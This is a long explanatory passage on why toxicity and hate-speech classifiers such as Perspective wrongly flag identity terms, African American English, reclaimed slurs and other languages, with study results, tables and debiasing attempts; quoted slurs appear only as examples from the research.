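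The results for "bisexual" suggest that word frequency explains only part of the problem. In Dixon and colleagues' data, the word was less common in toxic comments than in comments overall, yet it raised scores in both versions of Perspective. Neural networks tend to treat words that appear in similar contexts as similar, so the model may have applied what it had learned about "gay" to "bisexual". If so, balancing the data one term at a time won't always fix the problem.

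Templates are also much simpler than real comments, so Borkan and colleagues assembled 1.8 million comments from Civil Comments, labelled for toxicity, and had raters mark the identities mentioned in 450,000 of them. Raters could recognise references that a list of words would miss, such as "people who do not believe in any god". Overall, 8% of the comments were toxic, compared with 28% of those that mentioned gay or lesbian people, 21% of those that mentioned transgender people and 15% of those that mentioned men. Even comments that mentioned heterosexual people were toxic 23% of the time, probably because commenters seldom bring up heterosexuality except in an argument.

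On these comments, the repair worked mostly where Jigsaw had applied it. Version 6 did better on comments under 100 characters, the length of most of the text Jigsaw had added, but its results changed much less across comments of all lengths. Results did not improve for comments about Black and Asian people, groups for which Jigsaw had added no harmless text. Vasserman's slides describe the results on real data as "mixed".

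### Opening the problem to the public

Jigsaw then used the Civil Comments data in a public contest on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. More than 3,000 teams took part. Each team's score combined ordinary AUC with the three measures for nine groups, including Muslims, Black people, white people and people with a mental illness.

The scoring formula made it hard to win by neglecting a group. Code from MLE-bench, which reuses old Kaggle contests to test AI systems, shows that each of the three measures was averaged over the groups with a power mean:

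*M* = ((*m*₁⁻⁵ + *m*₂⁻⁵ + … + *m*₉⁻⁵) / 9)^(−1/5),

where *m*₁ to *m*₉ are the nine groups' AUCs. Raising a number below 1 to the power of −5 makes it larger, and the lowest AUCs grow the most, so they dominate the average. If eight groups have an AUC of 0.95 and one has 0.70, the ordinary average is 0.92 but the power mean is 0.89. The final score gave equal weight to ordinary AUC and the three power means.

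According to Vasserman, the winners used BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on a lot of text, and gave extra weight in training to comments that mentioned identities. Such a model starts with some knowledge of how words are used, so it needs fewer examples to learn that "gay" is usually just a description. But the contest could reward fairness only to the nine groups in its scoring formula, and Jigsaw had to choose those groups.

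### When the gap closes but the model is still bad

The public contest rewarded overall accuracy as well as equal treatment, and an experiment on sexist tweets shows why both are needed. Park, Shin and Fung (2018), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, trained classifiers on 18,000 tweets that earlier researchers had collected by searching for terms such as "feminazi". The classifiers labeled "You are a good woman" as sexist. The likely cause, as with "gay", was that the data had many sexist tweets that mentioned women and few harmless ones.

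One of their fixes was to add a copy of the training data with the genders swapped, so that every tweet about a woman had a matching tweet about a man. They combined this with word representations that other researchers had adjusted to remove gender stereotypes. For one type of neural network, the gap in false positive rates between sentences about men and sentences about women fell by 89%, and the gap in false negative rates fell by 98%. AUC on ordinary tweets fell only from 0.887 to 0.873.

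However, AUC on the template sentences rose only from 0.633 to 0.667, not far above guessing. The repaired model treated men and women almost equally but made many mistakes about both. Some of these mistakes may be due to the test, which used general insults to evaluate a model trained to spot sexism. A model trained on a different dataset of 60,000 tweets did much better without any repair. When it started with ordinary pre-trained word representations, its gaps stayed below 0.04 and its AUC on the templates was at least 0.995. Park and colleagues credit the second dataset's size, balance and more systematic collection. Their comparison suggests that gathering good data at the start works better than correcting a model afterwards.

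### Words that nobody listed

All these repairs required someone to know which words to fix. Dixon and colleagues drew up their list of identity terms by hand and hoped later work would remove that step. Personal names show how hard it would be to complete such a list.

*Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) tested a toxicity model on sentences that differed only in the person named. "I hate Justin Timberlake" scored 0.90, "I hate Katy Perry" 0.80, "I hate Taylor Swift" 0.74 and "I hate Rihanna" 0.69. The scores presumably differed because the names appeared in different contexts in the model's training text.

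The researchers then took 1,000 real comments from each of four collections, including Reddit and Facebook, and replaced a pronoun such as "he" or "she" in each comment with the names of controversial public figures. The gap between the highest and lowest score for the same comment averaged a little over 0.10. Politicians and actors tended to raise the score more than musicians and athletes did. Most individual changes were small, and even the names that raised scores most added only about 0.03 on average, but that is enough to change the label of a comment near the threshold. Prabhakaran and colleagues estimate that changing the name could flip the label of 10% to 40% of the comments marked toxic, depending on the threshold.

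Prabhakaran and colleagues' test needs no labels, because it only checks whether the score changes when the name does. But sometimes the score should change, as in their example of "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi". *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* raises the same difficulty for groups, since "black power" and "white power" differ by one identity term but have very different political meanings. That 2018 paper trained models to give similar scores when one identity term replaced another, but applied the rule only to harmless comments because swaps in toxic ones were more likely to change the meaning.

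### Later services and language models

Other companies' services still had the problem years after Jigsaw published its repair. In 2024, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues tested moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google alongside Perspective (*Lost in Moderation*, 2025). They reused Dixon and colleagues' templates, replacing terms for dominant groups with terms for marginalised ones. For most marginalised groups, the sentences got higher hate-speech scores than the versions naming dominant groups. The gap for "gay" was among the largest, averaging 0.24.

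The researchers also read a sample of each service's false positives. In 6% of Perspective's, the sentence was neutral and only the identity term seemed to have caused the mistake, compared with 15% to 27% for the other services. Jigsaw's years of work on identity terms are a plausible reason, though the audit couldn't establish the cause. However, on one dataset of mostly implicit hate speech, Perspective missed 75% of the hateful texts, while wrongly flagging only 1.2% of the harmless ones. Implicit hate speech often contains no slurs or group names, so a classifier that depends on those words will miss it.

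The pattern is harder to see in large language models. In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o whether harmless comments were toxic. It was more likely to be wrong when a comment contained an offensive word, but about half of the comments it wrongly flagged contained none.

To look for other causes, the researchers asked three models, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3.1 8B, to imagine who might have written each comment and in what situation. The imagined scenes involved politics, conspiracy theories and debates more often for comments the models had wrongly flagged than for comments they had correctly passed. This difference was larger for GPT-4 Turbo, even though it made fewer mistakes than the two weaker models. An imagined scene is not reliable evidence of why a model flagged a comment. But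 adding a short cue about a topic to the start of a comment also changed the false positive rate, which suggests that the topic itself affected the decision and that removing a few suspect words won't fix the problem.

### What if the labels are wrong?

Every measure based on false positives assumes that the raters are right about which comments are harmless. Borkan and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption "doesn't hold in all use cases". In *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues at Facebook point out that researchers often mention that labels may be biased but rarely measure the bias.

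Suppose 100 harmless comments mention a group, and raters wrongly label 20 of them toxic. A model trained on similar labels learns to flag exactly those 20. An auditor who treats the labels as correct will count 80 harmless comments, find that the model flagged none of them, and report a false positive rate of zero, when the true rate is 20%. If the model also never wrongly flags another group's accurately labeled comments, the audit will report the same false positive rate for both groups.

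*Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (Davani, Atari and colleagues, 2021) found evidence that raters' labels can vary with what they think of a group. In the study, 857 American adults rated the typical member of each of eight groups on traits such as friendliness and intelligence, then decided whether 56 social media posts mentioning those groups were hate speech. For each extra point they gave a group for intelligence on an eight-point scale, participants labelled about 3% more of the posts about it as hate speech. Ratings of warmth made no clear difference.

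The effect is small, and it may be even smaller on ordinary comments, because the researchers chose posts that earlier raters had disagreed about. Labels from 18 trained raters showed the opposite pattern. They marked fewer posts as hateful when the posts were about groups that English text associates with competence, but that may only reflect which groups people attack most. If the first result holds more widely, raters will miss some attacks on groups they look down on. Those attacks will then be labeled harmless in the test set, and when a classifier correctly flags them, the test will count them as false positives.

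Even with perfect labels, equal error rates may not be the right goal. Comments that mention gay people come from heated arguments more often than other comments do, so more of them are probably borderline. A careful human moderator would make more mistakes on them too. For this reason, Bakalar and colleagues prefer to look at comments that score right at the threshold and check what share in each group break the rule. If the share is 60% for one group and 30% for another, the system acts against the second group on weaker evidence. But an auditor still needs trustworthy labels to calculate those shares.

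Templates don't need raters, because the researcher decides in advance that "I am a gay man" is harmless. That works well for sentences everyone agrees on. The toxic half of the set is less neutral, because it labels "I hate all <IDENTITY>" as equally toxic for every group on the list, including men and white people. Facebook followed the same symmetric rule until 2020. Its later policy deliberately ranked "Gay people are disgusting" above "Men are pigs", so it would fail a test that required equal scores.

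Bakalar and colleagues deal with this by separating the rule from its implementation. The people who write a policy must decide whether it should protect some groups more than others, while engineers can check whether the system applies it equally well to everyone. By that standard, flagging harmless sentences was a failure of Perspective's implementation. Bakalar and colleagues describe repairs like Jigsaw's as "simply better machine learning", which a company might have wanted even if it cared only about accuracy. Jigsaw never had to persuade anyone that "I am a gay man" was harmless. Its task was much harder when classifiers flagged dialect and reclaimed slurs, because the raters had often called those comments toxic themselves.

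## Why was ordinary speech in some communities flagged?

In 2019, Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%. The second sentence is in African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary, and its speakers don't find the sentence offensive. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019), which reported the comparison, traced such scores to the labels raters gave.

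Sap and colleagues examined two collections of tweets that researchers often used to train classifiers. Davidson and others published the first in 2017, with 24,783 tweets that raters had labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. Founta and others published the second in 2018, with 99,996 tweets labelled as hateful, abusive, spam or none. Sap and colleagues used a program to estimate from each tweet's words how likely it was to be African American English, then measured how strongly that estimate correlated with the labels. In the Davidson data, the correlation with "offensive" was 0.42, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In the Founta data, the correlation with "abusive" was 0.35. The correlation with "hate speech" in the Davidson data was slightly below zero, so those raters seem to have found the dialect rude rather than hateful.

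The researchers then trained a classifier on each dataset and compared its mistakes on African American English with those on what the program classed as white-aligned English. They also ran the classifiers on two large sets of new tweets, one grouped by dialect and the other by the race each user had reported in a survey.

| | African American | White |
|---|---|---|
| Inoffensive tweets wrongly called offensive (Davidson data) | 46.3% | 9.0% |
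| Tweets wrongly called abusive (Founta data) | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Average probability of "offensive" for new tweets, by dialect (Davidson classifier) | 38.7% | 18.5% |
| Average probability of "offensive" for new tweets, by author's stated race (Davidson classifier) | 20.0% | 13.5% |

Overall accuracy would have hidden the problem. The classifier trained on the Davidson data correctly classified 94.3% of the tweets in African American English and only 87.5% of the white-aligned ones. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020), which used the same data, explains why. Raters had labelled 97% of the test tweets in African American English as toxic, so a classifier could have scored 97% on them by calling every one toxic.

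That also means the well-known 46.3% figure was probably calculated from very few tweets, since Xia and colleagues counted only 49 harmless tweets in the dialect. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be between about a third and 60%. Even the low end is far above 9%, and there was a similar gap in the Founta data, where raters found 29% of the dialect tweets harmless.

### What raters did when they knew the dialect

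Sap and colleagues also ran an experiment on raters, using 1,351 tweets from the two datasets. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, to say whether each tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. Some raters saw only the tweet. Others also saw its estimated dialect and were told to treat it as a clue to the author's race, and a separate group had to consider the author's likely race directly. Each tweet got five ratings under each set of instructions.

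The researchers counted "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1. When raters saw only the text of tweets in African American English, their average answer on whether the tweets could offend anyone was 0.55. When they also knew the dialect, the average was 0.44, and the share of "yes" answers fell from 42.5% to 33.1%. Thinking about the author's race had the same effect on this average, and it also lowered the average for whether raters were offended themselves from 0.33 to 0.25.

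This is the best evidence in the paper that the labels were part of the problem. The tweets were the same in every condition, so a real difference in how rude people are on Twitter can't explain the change. But it doesn't establish which ratings were right. Three quarters of the raters were white, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. They also didn't collect ratings from the people the tweets were written for.

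### Five datasets and several kinds of rater

Crowdworkers produced the Davidson and Founta labels, so better-informed raters might have avoided the problem. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, tested five datasets, including the one two of them had helped create. They trained a simple classifier on each dataset and applied it to tweets by people whose language, according to the dialect program Sap and colleagues used, mostly matched that of Black or white neighbourhoods.

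| Dataset and label | Who labelled it | Black-aligned tweets given the label | White-aligned tweets given the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy, sexism | The researchers | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Waseem, sexism | Feminist and anti-racism activists | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Davidson, offensive | Crowdworkers | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Golbeck, harassment | The researchers | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Founta, abusive | Crowdworkers | 17.8% | 8.0% |

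The classifier trained on the activists' labels marked black-aligned tweets as sexist almost twice as often as white-aligned ones. Choosing raters for their commitment to anti-racism therefore didn't remove the gap, although this classifier flagged few tweets from either group.

Part of the problem came from how Davidson and colleagues collected tweets for their dataset, before raters labelled any. They searched Twitter for terms on Hatebase, a crowdsourced list of hate-speech vocabulary. Some of those terms were common in everyday African American English, so the search collected too many tweets in the dialect, and nearly all of them contained a word that raters might object to. The researchers told raters to judge the whole tweet rather than any one word, however offensive. Many raters still marked tweets as offensive because of the word "n*gga", which the researchers describe as typically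 innocuous when African Americans use it with that spelling.

To see how much of the gap came from vocabulary, they repeated the comparison using only tweets that contained this word. The classifier trained on the Davidson data flagged almost all of them. It labeled 58% of the black-aligned tweets and 65% of the white-aligned ones as hate speech, and nearly all the rest as offensive. Because the word was 15 times as common in black-aligned tweets, flagging it in both groups affected black-aligned tweets far more.

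Some gaps remained even among tweets that shared a word. The classifier trained on the Founta data labeled 7.4% of black-aligned tweets containing "b*tch" as hate speech, compared with 2.7% of white-aligned ones. Davidson and colleagues suspect the classifier had also learned to associate more innocuous features of the dialect with abuse, but they didn't examine which features it used.

### How far can these comparisons be trusted?

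The dialect program is a weak point in both papers because it works by counting words. If "n*gga" raises the estimate that a tweet is African American English and also makes raters call the tweet offensive, dialect estimates and offensiveness ratings will be correlated even if raters object to nothing else about the dialect. The program also can't identify a person's race, since many African Americans don't write in the dialect online and some other people do.

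Sap and colleagues' survey data avoids this problem because the Twitter users reported their own race. In that data, the classifier trained on the Davidson data gave tweets by African Americans an average 20.0% probability of being offensive, compared with 13.5% for tweets by white people. This ratio of about 1.5 better estimates the effect on African American users in general than the larger figures, which describe tweets written heavily in the dialect.

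Both papers also assume that neither group's tweets are more toxic on average. Without that assumption, a higher rate of flagging for one group could reflect more abuse in its tweets. Davidson and colleagues argue that white-aligned tweets should, if anything, contain more racism, since white people often direct racist abuse at African Americans. Sap and colleagues say that testing the assumption would require a deep understanding of each community's norms for swearing and insults.

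It would also require deciding whether rudeness or driving people away matters more in Jigsaw's definition. Friends who swear at each other affectionately may be rude, but they don't drive anyone away, so whether flagging them is a mistake depends on that choice.

### Why automatic repairs did little

Jigsaw had reduced the problem with identity terms by adding text that it could safely label as harmless. This approach is harder to apply to dialect, because any method that assumes the raters' labels are correct also reproduces their view of the dialect.

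Xia and colleagues tried to build a classifier that couldn't detect dialect. An encoder turned each tweet into a list of numbers, from which one network predicted whether the tweet was toxic and another, called the adversary, guessed whether it was in African American English. Training alternated between improving the adversary's guesses and adjusting the rest of the system to minimise

α × *L*(toxicity prediction, rater's label) + (1 − α) × *L*(adversary's guess, 0.5).

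Here *L* measures how far a prediction is from its target, and α, which the researchers set to 0.05, controls the balance between the two aims. The first part rewards the system for agreeing with the raters. The second part is smallest when the adversary gives every tweet a 50% chance of being in the dialect, which means the numbers no longer help it guess which tweets are.

On the Founta data, the classifier called 17.7% of harmless tweets in African American English abusive, down from 20.9%, and its accuracy fell by about one percentage point. On the Davidson data, the share rose from 38.3% to 42.6%, but there were only 49 harmless tweets in the dialect, so the difference is about two tweets. When the researchers kept training to remove more information about dialect, accuracy eventually dropped sharply. This would be expected if the labels themselves depend on dialect, because a classifier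 that can't recognise the dialect can't reproduce those labels.

Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) tested other methods on the Founta data in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*. One method first trains a crude model on the estimated dialect alone, then trains the main classifier alongside it, which encourages the main classifier to learn whatever dialect can't explain. Another keeps only the third of the tweets that are hardest for a model to classify, on the theory that training on the easy ones leads it to rely on superficial cues.

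They then tried changing the labels instead. They gave GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, four examples of African American English paired with white-aligned versions and had it translate tweets the same way. If a tweet was labeled "toxic" but a classifier rated its translation harmless, they changed the label to "harmless". This changed the labels of 954 of the 8,260 tweets in the dialect that had been labeled toxic, or 12%.

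| Training method | Harmless tweets in the dialect wrongly flagged | White users' tweets flagged | African American users' tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 16.8% | 7.2% | 12.6% |
| Main classifier trained with a dialect-only model | 16.1% | 7.5% | 12.6% |
| Hardest third of tweets | 13.7% | 6.4% | 11.7% |
| Relabelled data | 12.7% | 6.9% | 10.6% |

Training on the hardest third of the data reduced false positives in the dialect, but it also reduced flags on white users' tweets, so the gap between the two groups hardly changed. Relabelling, which corrected about one in nine labels in the dialect, narrowed the gap from 5.4 percentage points to 3.7. This was slightly better than the automatic methods, one of which narrowed the gap to 4.3 points by filtering the data differently.

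Three of the researchers checked 50 of the new labels and, on average, agreed with only 84%. GPT-3 translated "Retweet if you fuck with this!!!!" as "Retweet if you like this!", which keeps the meaning, but removing rude words along with the dialect could make an actual insult look harmless. Zhou and colleagues warned against using the method in practice, since GPT-3 had probably seen little African American English and sometimes produced toxic text itself. They recommended hiring speakers of the dialect to label the data.

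The problem persisted in later tests of widely used tools. In *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024) compared six scoring tools on tweets, YouTube film reviews and two collections of spoken interviews. Most of the tools gave worse scores to people who used more expressions from a dictionary of African American English, even after the researchers accounted for grammar and subject matter. The effect was stronger in the online text than in the interviews.

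One of their examples contains no slur or swear word. Perspective scored "I can't forget you" at 0.04 and "Cant fuhgit you" at 0.24. A version of Detoxify with "unbiased" in its name scored them at 0.02 and 0.53. Classifiers may score any unusual spelling as more toxic, so this pair doesn't prove that they respond to the dialect itself, but people who write in the dialect get higher scores either way.

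### Who is speaking, and to whom?

The difficulty is broader than dialect, because the same words can be friendly or hostile depending on who says them to whom. In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) used Perspective to score tweets by prominent American drag queens. Perspective rated a significant number of the drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

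The researchers attribute this partly to mock impoliteness, in which people trade insults that everyone involved understands as play. Drag queens call one form of it "reading" and, according to *The use of ‘reading’ as an interactional practice of mock impoliteness*, value it as a way of "building a thick skin" for a hostile world. But raters who see one line on its own cannot tell that it is play.

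The comparison with white nationalists mixes two problems. Perspective misread friendly insults. It also measured rudeness rather than intolerance, so it could miss a white nationalist's polite argument for expelling a minority.

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) introduced a test that distinguishes the words people use from their purpose in using them. The team reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 people at 16 British, German and American charities and campaign groups that deal with online hate. Several interviewees complained that moderation systems punish people for quoting abuse to condemn it. The team used this work to draw up 29 tests containing 3,728 short English sentences. Each harmless sentence closely resembles a hateful one, as with "I love immigrants" and "I hate immigrants".

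One test covers reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of the targeted group have adopted for their own use, as in "I'm the freshest n*gga in the room". The researchers tested two versions of the language model BERT, which they had trained on the Davidson and Founta data, and two commercial services, Perspective and SiftNinja. They used Perspective's score for attacks on identity, with a threshold of 0.5.

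| Test | BERT, Davidson data | BERT, Founta data | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reclaimed slurs | 39.5% | 33.3% | 28.4% | 18.5% |
| Harmless swearing | 99.0% | 100% | 98.0% | 100% |
| Rejections of hate, such as "No Muslim deserves to die" | 12.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Quoting hate to condemn it | 26.6% | 32.9% | 15.6% | 79.8% |
| All hateful sentences | 75.5% | 65.5% | 89.5% | 9.0% |

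The figures are the share of sentences each system classified correctly. SiftNinja's good results on some harmless sentences mean little, because it let nearly everything through and caught only 9% of the hateful ones. Even so, it flagged most of the reclaimed slurs.

Perspective averaged 28.4%, but its results varied sharply by word. The published results imply that it correctly passed 12 of the 15 reclaimed uses of "queer" and 11 of the 15 of "b*tch". It passed none of the 51 sentences containing "n*gga" or either of two anti-gay slurs, regardless of the rest of the sentence.

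Five trained raters checked every sentence, and for 99.4% of the sentences at least four agreed with the intended label. People could therefore usually tell hateful uses from harmless ones without knowing who wrote them, so missing information about the author doesn't fully explain the systems' failures. Röttger and colleagues achieved this agreement by choosing clear cases. They dropped sentences that raters disputed, and they left out humour, which includes most insults traded by drag queens, because people disagree about when a joke is hateful.

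A site has to decide whose use of a word is acceptable when the text alone doesn't make that clear. Davidson and colleagues discuss the criticism that raters should never mark "n*gga" as offensive, because it is so widespread in African American English. They agree that nobody should penalise African Americans for using it, but ask what a site should do when a white user applies it to a Black user. Permitting the word for everyone would let some abuse through, but the site would need to know people's race to permit it only for Black users. Davidson and colleagues don't offer a rule that avoids both problems.

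### Does it help to show the conversation?

One possible remedy is to show raters more of the conversation. *Toxicity Detection* (2020) tested this with two groups of raters. One saw only the comments, while the other also saw the discussion's title and the comment being replied to. The second group called a slightly larger share toxic. According to *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021), 5% of the 250 labels flipped, which is only about a dozen comments, mostly from harmless to toxic.

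*Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021) describes a larger experiment, in which people judged 10,000 posts alongside the preceding post. Civil Comments raters had already judged the same posts without context. The raters who saw the context found fewer posts toxic. The paper calls this result consistent with the team's 2020 experiment, but the 2020 paper reports the opposite. Because the larger study compared new ratings with old ones, a change in the raters could also explain some of the difference.

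Context can make a comment seem more or less toxic. "Yes, I agree" becomes alarming if it answers a call for violence, while an apparent insult may turn out to be a quotation. The 2020 paper notes that such changes may partly cancel out in the total. The average effect can therefore understate the errors a site makes when it decides whether to remove each comment without considering its context.

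Showing raters the whole thread isn't a simple solution either. In preliminary trials for *Toxicity Detection*, raters who saw more of the preceding comments tended to ignore them all. The researchers settled on showing one earlier comment and asking how toxic it was, to make sure that raters read it. One comment may not be enough to identify mock impoliteness, because raters would need to know that the two people are friends, or at least that they belong to a community where such insults are normal.

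### Do newer systems do better in other languages?

HateCheck covered only English. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended it to ten more languages but left out reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalents. Evidence about harmless speech outside English therefore comes mainly from other kinds of sentences, such as those that quote hate to condemn it.

In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) compared five openly available systems on both test sets: a list of offensive words, a multilingual toxicity classifier and three guard models from 2025. All three have ties to Tuteliq, which develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour in conversations. One is its founder and chief executive, another is its chief scientific officer, and the third advises it. They didn't test Tuteliq's products, but the company stands to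 gain if people accept their argument.

For each language, the researchers compared implicit hate (hateful statements without slurs, swearing or explicit insults) with harmless sentences that look hateful. They used AUC to measure how well each system ranked the hateful sentences above the harmless ones. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Native speakers had given yes-or-no answers when the test sets were built, and the word list doesn't produce scores, so the figure for each is the average of the share of hateful sentences flagged and the share of harmless ones left unflagged.

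| Language | Word list | Toxicity classifier | Qwen3Guard, small | Qwen3Guard, large | PolyGuard | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| French | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Arabic | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi (in Latin script) | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

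Across all eleven languages, the systems did reliably worse than native speakers in 51 of 55 combinations of system and language. The four exceptions all involved guard models, which fell reliably short in their other 29 combinations. Three of the exceptions were in French, where native speakers themselves called 55% of the supposedly harmless sentences hateful, so matching them there mostly shows how contested the French sentences are.

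The larger guard models were much better than the older kind of classifier in nine of the languages, with an average AUC of 0.81. In Arabic and Hindi they barely improved on the small one. The test may explain part of the shortfall, because developers built these models to judge requests to an assistant under a broad safety policy, not to moderate hate speech. The results are weak evidence about how well the models do their intended job, but they are a reason for caution at any site that wants to use one as a general moderator.

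A single threshold can also work very differently across languages. The toxicity classifier typically gave harmless sentences a score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. At a threshold of 0.5, it missed 54% of the implicit hate in French and only 25% in Portuguese, but it flagged more of the harmless sentences in Portuguese.

### Do false alarms and missed harm share a cause?

Sabadin and colleagues argue that false positives in a dialect and missed abuse in less common languages both happen because systems classify a message by its vocabulary and not by what its author is doing. Researchers usually treat the first as a fairness problem and the second as a shortage of data. A system that has learned to associate certain words with harm will flag harmless messages that contain them and miss threats and insults expressed in words it hasn't learned. Sabadin and colleagues point out that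 African American English is a variety of English, the language for which developers have the most data, so a lack of data can't be the whole explanation.

HateCheck's results fit this account. Systems handled harmless swearing almost perfectly but failed on reclaimed slurs, probably because ordinary training text contains plenty of harmless swearing and few reclaimed slurs. Changing the word list reduced one kind of error but increased the other. The list flagged 53% of the harmless English sentences and missed 61% of the implicit hate. When the researchers restored some very common words they had removed, it missed only 46% of the implicit hate but flagged 70% of the harmless sentences.

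Fixing one kind of error can make the other worse, and a report on false positives alone can mislead. PolyGuard flagged a smaller share of harmless sentences in Hindi than in any other language, but it also missed 40% of the implicit hate in Hindi, compared with less than 1% in English. In Arabic, it flagged 69% of the harmless sentences, more than in any other language, and missed 16% of the implicit hate, more than in any language except Hindi. Arabic speakers who relied on it would have more of their harmless sentences flagged than English speakers would, and get less protection from implicit hate.

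However, these results don't prove that vocabulary is the cause. Any system that ranks sentences poorly will flag many harmless ones, miss many hateful ones, or both, whatever the reason. The guard models may process Arabic less accurately than English, in which case the cause would be a shortage of data after all. The hateful and harmless sentences also weren't matched pairs, so they differ in more than their purpose.

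Sabadin and colleagues' proposed solution is to train systems to recognise acts such as demanding money or isolating someone, but it remains untested. They say suitable test sets don't yet exist for grooming, coercion or scams. Their own example shows why such tests would be hard to build. "Don't tell your mum about our chats" is a warning sign when an unknown adult sends it to a 13-year-old, but not when the child's older sibling is planning a surprise present. To tell the two apart, a system would have to know who was writing and read the rest of the conversation. The researchers acknowledge that this would expose more of people's ordinary private speech to analysis.

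## Whose judgement does a model learn when raters disagree?

Suppose 70% of a pool of raters belong to group A and 30% to group B, and 20% of group A and 80% of group B call a certain comment toxic. Across the pool, 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 80% = 38% call it toxic, so a majority vote of the whole pool would label it "not toxic". But developers usually pay for only a few ratings of each comment, and a small panel can easily vote the other way.

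| Raters drawn at random | Chance that most of them say "toxic" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 32% |
| 5 | 28% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 101 | Under 1% |

The result depends heavily on who is on the panel. A panel of five raters from group A would return "toxic" about 6% of the time, and a panel of five from group B would do so about 94% of the time.

A larger panel removes the luck in which raters are picked, but group A's view then decides the label every time. Training on many small panels has a similar effect. If a developer collects thousands of similar comments and has five random raters vote on each, about 28% of the labels will be "toxic". The model will learn to give such comments a score of about 0.28, which is too low for most sites to act on. On those sites, the view of most people in group B has no effect on what gets removed.

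Training on proportions, as Wulczyn and colleagues did, would raise the score to 0.38 and show that people disagreed. But it would still hide the division between the groups, because a comment that 38% of each group disliked would get the same label.

### Who objects to what?

Real pools of raters divide along many lines at once. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar, Kelley and colleagues recruited 17,280 Americans through Mechanical Turk to rate 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Five people rated each comment on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic", and all five gave the same rating to only 15% of them. The researchers deliberately chose more of the kinds of comments that had divided people in a pilot study, so ordinary comments would produce more agreement.

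The researchers then estimated how each trait changed the odds that someone would rate a random comment at least moderately toxic, holding the other traits constant.

| Rater | Compared with | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Religion very important to them | Religion not important | 1.84 |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 |
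| Racial or ethnic minority | Not a minority | 1.13 |
| Conservative | Liberal | 1.02 (no reliable difference) |
| Has witnessed toxic content | Has not | 0.78 |

Multiplying the odds by 1.64 would raise the chance that a rater calls a comment toxic from 20% to 29%. Religious raters and LGBTQ+ raters both flagged more comments than other people did, but they may have been objecting to different comments. Religious raters were most inclined to report profanity and threats, while LGBTQ+ raters were most inclined to report threats.

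Perspective's scores often differed from these raters' judgements. The typical rater found only about half of the comments Perspective scored above 0.9 at least moderately toxic. "Holy shit, you are perfect!" scored 0.83, although all five raters called it not at all toxic. Profanity the raters didn't mind appeared in 82% of the 100 comments Perspective most overrated, while 39 of the 100 it most underrated attacked minorities, women or LGBTQ+ people.

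Knowing a rater's demographic group did little to close this gap. When the researchers gave each group its own Perspective threshold, accuracy at predicting what people wanted to see rose by at most 21% over a single threshold, and separate thresholds by politics or LGBTQ+ status made no difference. A separate threshold for each person raised accuracy from 37% to 68%, but that comparison overstates the benefit because the single threshold flagged nearly everything. A filter that flagged nothing would probably have been right about 65% of the time. The researchers also seem to have tested each person's threshold on the same few comments they used to choose it.

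### Beliefs about race

Conservatives and liberals were about equally likely to flag a random comment, but opposite reactions to different kinds of comment could have cancelled out. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) looked at three kinds separately in *Annotators with Attitudes*. They had 641 Americans rate the same 15 posts: five that were prejudiced against Black people, five in African American English and five with swear words. The participants then answered questions about their beliefs, including a scale for racist beliefs that measured resentment towards minorities and denial that racial inequality exists.

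| Correlation with | Anti-Black posts rated racist | Dialect posts rated racist | Swearing rated offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 | No reliable link |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.17 |
| Traditional values | −0.24 | No reliable link | 0.25 |

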